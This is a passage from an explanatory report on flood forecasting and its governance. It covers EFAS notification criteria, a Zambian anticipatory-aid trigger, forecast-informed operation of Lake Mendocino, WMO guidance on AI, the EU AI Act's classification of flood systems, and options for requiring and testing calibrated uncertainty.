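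EFAS runs dozens of weather forecasts, but the 50% condition means it sends a formal notification at about the same point as a system that published only a well-calibrated median. A river with a 35% chance of a 5-year flood stands out on the EFAS summary map but doesn't meet the formal conditions. The duty officer can still send an informal notification.

An earlier EFAS rule had a lower probability threshold but made forecasters wait until three forecasts in a row showed a 30% chance in one of two ensembles. It also required at least one single-value forecast to agree and a catchment larger than 2,000 square kilometres. Dropping the wait is consistent with Roulin's finding that a second confirming forecast added no value.

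EFAS applies stricter conditions when it requests satellite images of a flood in advance. The median must pass the 20-year level, and the flood must generally start within 24 to 36 hours, according to EFAS.

PreventionWeb's *European Flood Awareness System technical assessment* rates EFAS's overall performance as good during the floods in northern Germany's Ems, Weser and Elbe catchments in December 2023 and January 2024. It counts 17 notifications, of which 11 were formal, five informal and one for a flash flood. It also finds that notifications could have been more accurate and earlier on some rivers, and that staff made some mistakes in applying the protocol. The assessment covers a period of severe flooding, so it can't show how often EFAS raises false alarms in quieter months.

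### Aid before a flood in Zambia

An early action protocol is an agreement to release aid money when a forecast passes a set trigger. The Zambia Red Cross had one for river floods, funded by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), from October 2020 to October 2025. It used GloFAS forecasts at 32 river stations, according to the Anticipation Hub, an information platform for such programs.

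Published accounts differ on the trigger. The Hub's description of the program gives a 10-year flood, but Anticipation Hub's *Zambia's Early Action Protocols in practice* gives a 20-year flood. Across 32 stations, one would expect 3.2 floods a year at or above the 10-year level, twice the 1.6 expected at or above the 20-year level.

The 20-year figure also appears in the trigger statement for the January 2023 activation, the only one described in detail. Anticipation Hub's *EAP Activation Zambia Floods 2023* quotes the statement, which specifies seven days' notice, more than 1,000 households and a "100% threshold". If that threshold means every ensemble member had to pass the flood level, the trigger was far stricter than the one EFAS uses.

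The forecast met the trigger on 24 January. The IFRC allocated about 80,900 Swiss francs, and the Red Cross assisted 12,000 people, according to the IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Final Report* (2023). That is less than seven francs per person. The protocol allowed the Red Cross to spread warnings and hand out supplies such as blankets, mosquito nets and plastic sheets.

A fund that pays out for a false alarm may have nothing left for the next flood, which is a good reason for a stricter trigger, even though aid this cheap would normally justify acting at a low probability. The payment figures show that aid reached people, but not whether the trigger directed it to the right places. Judging that would require comparing the forecasts with the floods that followed, including in districts where the forecast stayed below the trigger.

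The protocol may have lapsed. A later IFRC plan, written after large funding cuts, lists a flood protocol for Zambia among the tools still to be developed.

### Releasing water from Lake Mendocino

Forecast-informed reservoir operations let a dam store more water when no storm is coming and release it before one arrives. For Lake Mendocino in northern California, researchers designed a rule that uses every member of a river ensemble:

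1. Add each member's forecast inflow to the water already in the reservoir, assuming no release.
2. For each lead time, work out the share of members that exceed the storage limit.
3. Compare that share with a risk tolerance that rises with lead time. One demonstration allowed 0% for the first two days, 10% on day three and 80% on day seven.
4. Release enough water to bring the share down to the tolerance at every lead time, within the limits of the river downstream.

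Suppose a reservoir has room for 20 million cubic metres, and the ten members of an ensemble forecast three-day inflows of 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 30 and 40 million. Four members exceed the limit, but a tolerance of 10% allows only one to do so, so the operator has to release 10 million cubic metres to make room for the inflow of 30 million. If the ensemble had half its proper spread around the same average, the second-highest inflow would be 24.75 million and the operator would release only 4.75 million, leaving the reservoir too full before a large storm.

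Researchers simulated the rule with forecasts reconstructed for 1985 to 2010. The lake's median storage at the end of the water year rose by about 25 million cubic metres, and flows above flood stage did not increase downstream at Hopland. However, a 26-year period has only a 23% chance of containing a 100-year flood.

The dam's official manual may end up with a simpler rule. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* describes a draft update based on the National Weather Service's five-day single-value forecasts. The update would let operators keep up to about 14 million cubic metres of water in space otherwise reserved for floods. Beginning in the 2019 water year, operators tested the procedures under temporary exemptions from the old manual.

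There is some evidence for using single-value forecasts here. *Development of Forecast Information Requirements* found that the average rainfall of a US weather ensemble was less accurate than the California Nevada River Forecast Center's single-value forecast for the first five days. However, this comparison used only the ensemble's average, so it didn't test the ensemble's probabilities. The worst single-value five-day forecast of little or no rain was also about 76 mm too low, and roughly 6 million cubic metres of unexpected water flowed into the lake.

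### What the World Meteorological Organization asks for

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, has issued guidelines on checking river forecasts against what happened. WMO says these checks are meant to improve the forecasting system and to help users by measuring the forecasts' skill and uncertainty.

WMO calls rigorous verification essential before any operational use of AI. In October 2025, its congress endorsed the use of AI in forecasting but said that national weather and water services should keep their authoritative role. A WMO session on hydrology in July 2026 likewise treated AI as an aid to operational forecasters, not a replacement for them, according to WMO's *Smart Hydrology* (2026).

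An agency that follows this advice would test a neural network before using it and keep a forecaster responsible for the warning. The advice includes no standard for how well calibrated the network must be for a 50-year flood. As guidance, it also creates no binding duty to publish a probability.

### Flood models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses and doesn't include general flood forecasting. The closest entries are safety components of critical infrastructure and systems that dispatch emergency services.

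The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place a forecasting system under the emergency entry only if its provider specifically intends it to decide when or where to send emergency services. The table applies the draft to four kinds of flood system. The third row is an inference from the Commission's example of a wildfire system.

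| System | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General river forecast | Not high-risk | It has no link to the dispatch of emergency services |
| Flood-risk data for placing barriers or crews in advance, which analysts and a commander check | Exempt | It only prepares a human assessment |
| System that recommends where to send rescue crews during a flood | High-risk | It helps decide where emergency services go |
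| System that links live water levels to lock management for road traffic | High-risk if the operator is officially a critical entity | It directly protects road infrastructure |

An ordinary flood-warning model therefore isn't high-risk, even if a town evacuates because of its forecast. The system would probably become high-risk if the developer added a feature that ranked streets for the fire service to clear. Having a person approve each recommendation wouldn't be enough to change that, since the Commission classes its wildfire example as high-risk even though staff make the final decisions.

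The infrastructure entry covers fewer flood defenses than its name suggests. It includes the supply of water, but the draft interprets this as drinking water and wastewater and doesn't mention levees or flood-control reservoirs. An AI system that controlled the gates of a drinking-water dam might qualify if it protected the dam itself and a government had identified the operator as critical. The draft excludes systems that only provide information.

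The EU has since amended the definition of a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider must intend the system to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A flood-warning model could meet that description, but it would still have to be part of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure. The classification could also change, because the Commission's guidelines are a draft and the Commission says its examples are not exhaustive.

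Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, such as a jammed river gauge in the case of a flood model. Article 15 doesn't specify an accuracy metric for floods. A provider could therefore report a high Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which depends mostly on ordinary days, and an agency would still know little about the model's accuracy in the largest floods.

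These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary of the amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to the legal blog datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Providers of exempt systems must still document why the systems qualify for the exemption and enter them in an EU database.

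None of these rules or protocols requires anyone to publish uncertainty with a flood warning, though a national law could. Even for a high-risk system, the accuracy figures in the instructions go to the agency that uses it, and residents may never see them. The EFAS criteria determine when EFAS contacts a national authority, but not what that authority tells the public.

### Requiring a method, a margin or a result

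A government that wanted to impose such a duty could most simply prescribe a method, such as "use an ensemble". An inspector can easily check this, but an agency could comply without making anyone safer. For example, it could train one network ten times from different random starts, even though Gallant and Wilson found that the spread of such networks' predictions was far too narrow at high flows. It could also run a good weather ensemble but publish only the average.

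Running a neural network 50 times takes little computing power, but a poorly funded agency would also need the weather data, a reliable connection and staff who understand the results. It could avoid most of that cost by using the free probabilities from GloFAS. That would satisfy the rule even if nobody had tested GloFAS on the country's rivers.

A rule could also prescribe the width of the uncertainty band, for example by adding half a metre to every forecast crest. The town that floods at 5.0 metres would then act at a forecast of 4.5 metres. Like the fixed trigger of 4.18 metres, this margin would make the town act too late before a thunderstorm, when the forecast is least certain. Multiplying every band by the same factor also fails, because errors grow faster than the spread.

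Forecasters could also cancel out part of the margin. If a forecaster who already adds 20 centimetres for caution stops doing so once the rule adds 50, the published crest would rise by only 30. Adding a margin costs the agency almost nothing, but acting on the extra warnings can be expensive. One more activation like Zambia's in 2023 would use 80,900 francs of aid money.

A performance requirement would let agencies choose their own method but make them show that their forecast probabilities are calibrated on large floods at comparable sites. This is closest to what an official needs, but agencies could pass such a test with poor forecasts, particularly by combining results from different rivers.

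| River type | Forecasts | Stated chance of a flood | Floods predicted | Floods observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep streams | 100 | 5% | 5 | 10 |
| Lowland rivers | 100 | 15% | 15 | 10 |
| All rivers | 200 | 10% on average | 20 | 20 |

The combined result looks perfect, but a town on a steep stream that evacuates when the forecast chance of flooding reaches 8% would stay when the real chance was 10%. A developer could also choose easy rivers or count 2-year floods as large. To prevent these problems, the rule would need to fix the test rivers and flood sizes in advance and require separate results for each type of river and lead time. It would also need a score that rewards sharpness as well as calibration.

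Testing performance is the most demanding option. An agency with 20 gauges would need a century to collect the 2,000 gauge-years of data that can reveal a large fault in a model's probabilities for 100-year floods. A fairer rule would make the developer of a global model pay for tests on comparable rivers in other countries and publish the results. The local agency would then need to check only whether its rivers resemble the test rivers in size, steepness and climate, and whether the model was trained on data from a local gauge.

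### Testing in stages before deployment

A performance rule also has to say when the tests should happen and who should check them. Li and colleagues, who found that Google's first model missed most large floods, propose four steps for any AI model that supports real decisions:

1. Develop the model according to good modeling practice.
2. Evaluate it with measures that suit its intended use, check how far the results depend on the chosen scoring rules, and compare it with the best system already in use there.
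3. Test whether it is suitable and reliable in the setting where people will use it.
4. Deploy it.

They match these steps to an existing technology readiness scale, which runs from research through prototypes and products to deployment. They also want independent reviewers to check the process.

The second step would have added the most in Google's case. Testing several thresholds and time windows before launch would have shown how much the reported accuracy depended on them. Agencies would also have learned from the comparison with local systems whether Google's forecasts were better than what they already had.

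For the third step, an agency could run the model alongside its existing system without issuing warnings based on the model's forecasts. This trial would reveal late data, failed gauges and confusing displays, but even two years at 200 gauges should record only about four 100-year floods.

The steps don't include a pass mark, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the same results justify deploying the model. They also end with deployment, but developers keep changing their systems afterward, as Google did with its river model and ECMWF with EFAS. An agency would need to repeat at least the evaluation after each major change.

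A strict sequence could also delay help for places that have no forecasts. If a model must beat a local system before it can move forward, developers need a different comparison where no such system exists. They could use GloFAS, or a simple rule that warns when the water at an upstream gauge passes a fixed level.

### When there are too few floods to test

Even a good record may be weak evidence that a model's uncertainty band is wide enough. Suppose the last ten large floods on comparable rivers all fell inside a model's 90% band. If the band missed 26% of such floods, ten successes in a row would still happen by chance about 5% of the time. Researchers can extend the record by generating artificial forecasts for older storms, as they have done for Lake Mendocino. But they base the errors in those forecasts on recent years, so the forecasts would still omit any error that appears only in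 record-breaking floods.

An agency could switch to a fallback when a forecast goes beyond the tested range. This works best if the fallback uses different information, such as radar checked by a forecaster or upstream gauge readings phoned to the town by a volunteer. Another river model may help little, since it probably has no better record on 100-year floods. Upstream readings give less notice than a forecast, so the agency would have to decide in advance which actions can wait for them.

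Widening the margin makes sense when tests show which way the errors tend to go. If forecasts run increasingly low as floods grow from the 2-year to the 20-year size, it is reasonable to assume a 100-year forecast will be at least as far off. The agency should raise those forecasts as well as widen the bands, and describe the adjustment as a judgment, because it has no 100-year floods to check the new percentages against.

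The agency could also limit an untested model to advisory use, so that forecasters can consult it but its output never triggers a warning or payment automatically. That suits a country with a capable flood service. In a village where Flood Hub is the only forecast, people have no better source even if it is labelled advisory, and they may treat it as the official warning anyway.

A protocol could combine these options by requiring more evidence for actions that would do more harm if the forecast were wrong. An untested forecast could be enough to call in a night crew or move blankets to a dry building, because a false alarm would do little harm. For an evacuation, the protocol could require a named official to confirm the danger from rain reports or upstream readings, and set a time by which that person must decide even if the readings never arrive.
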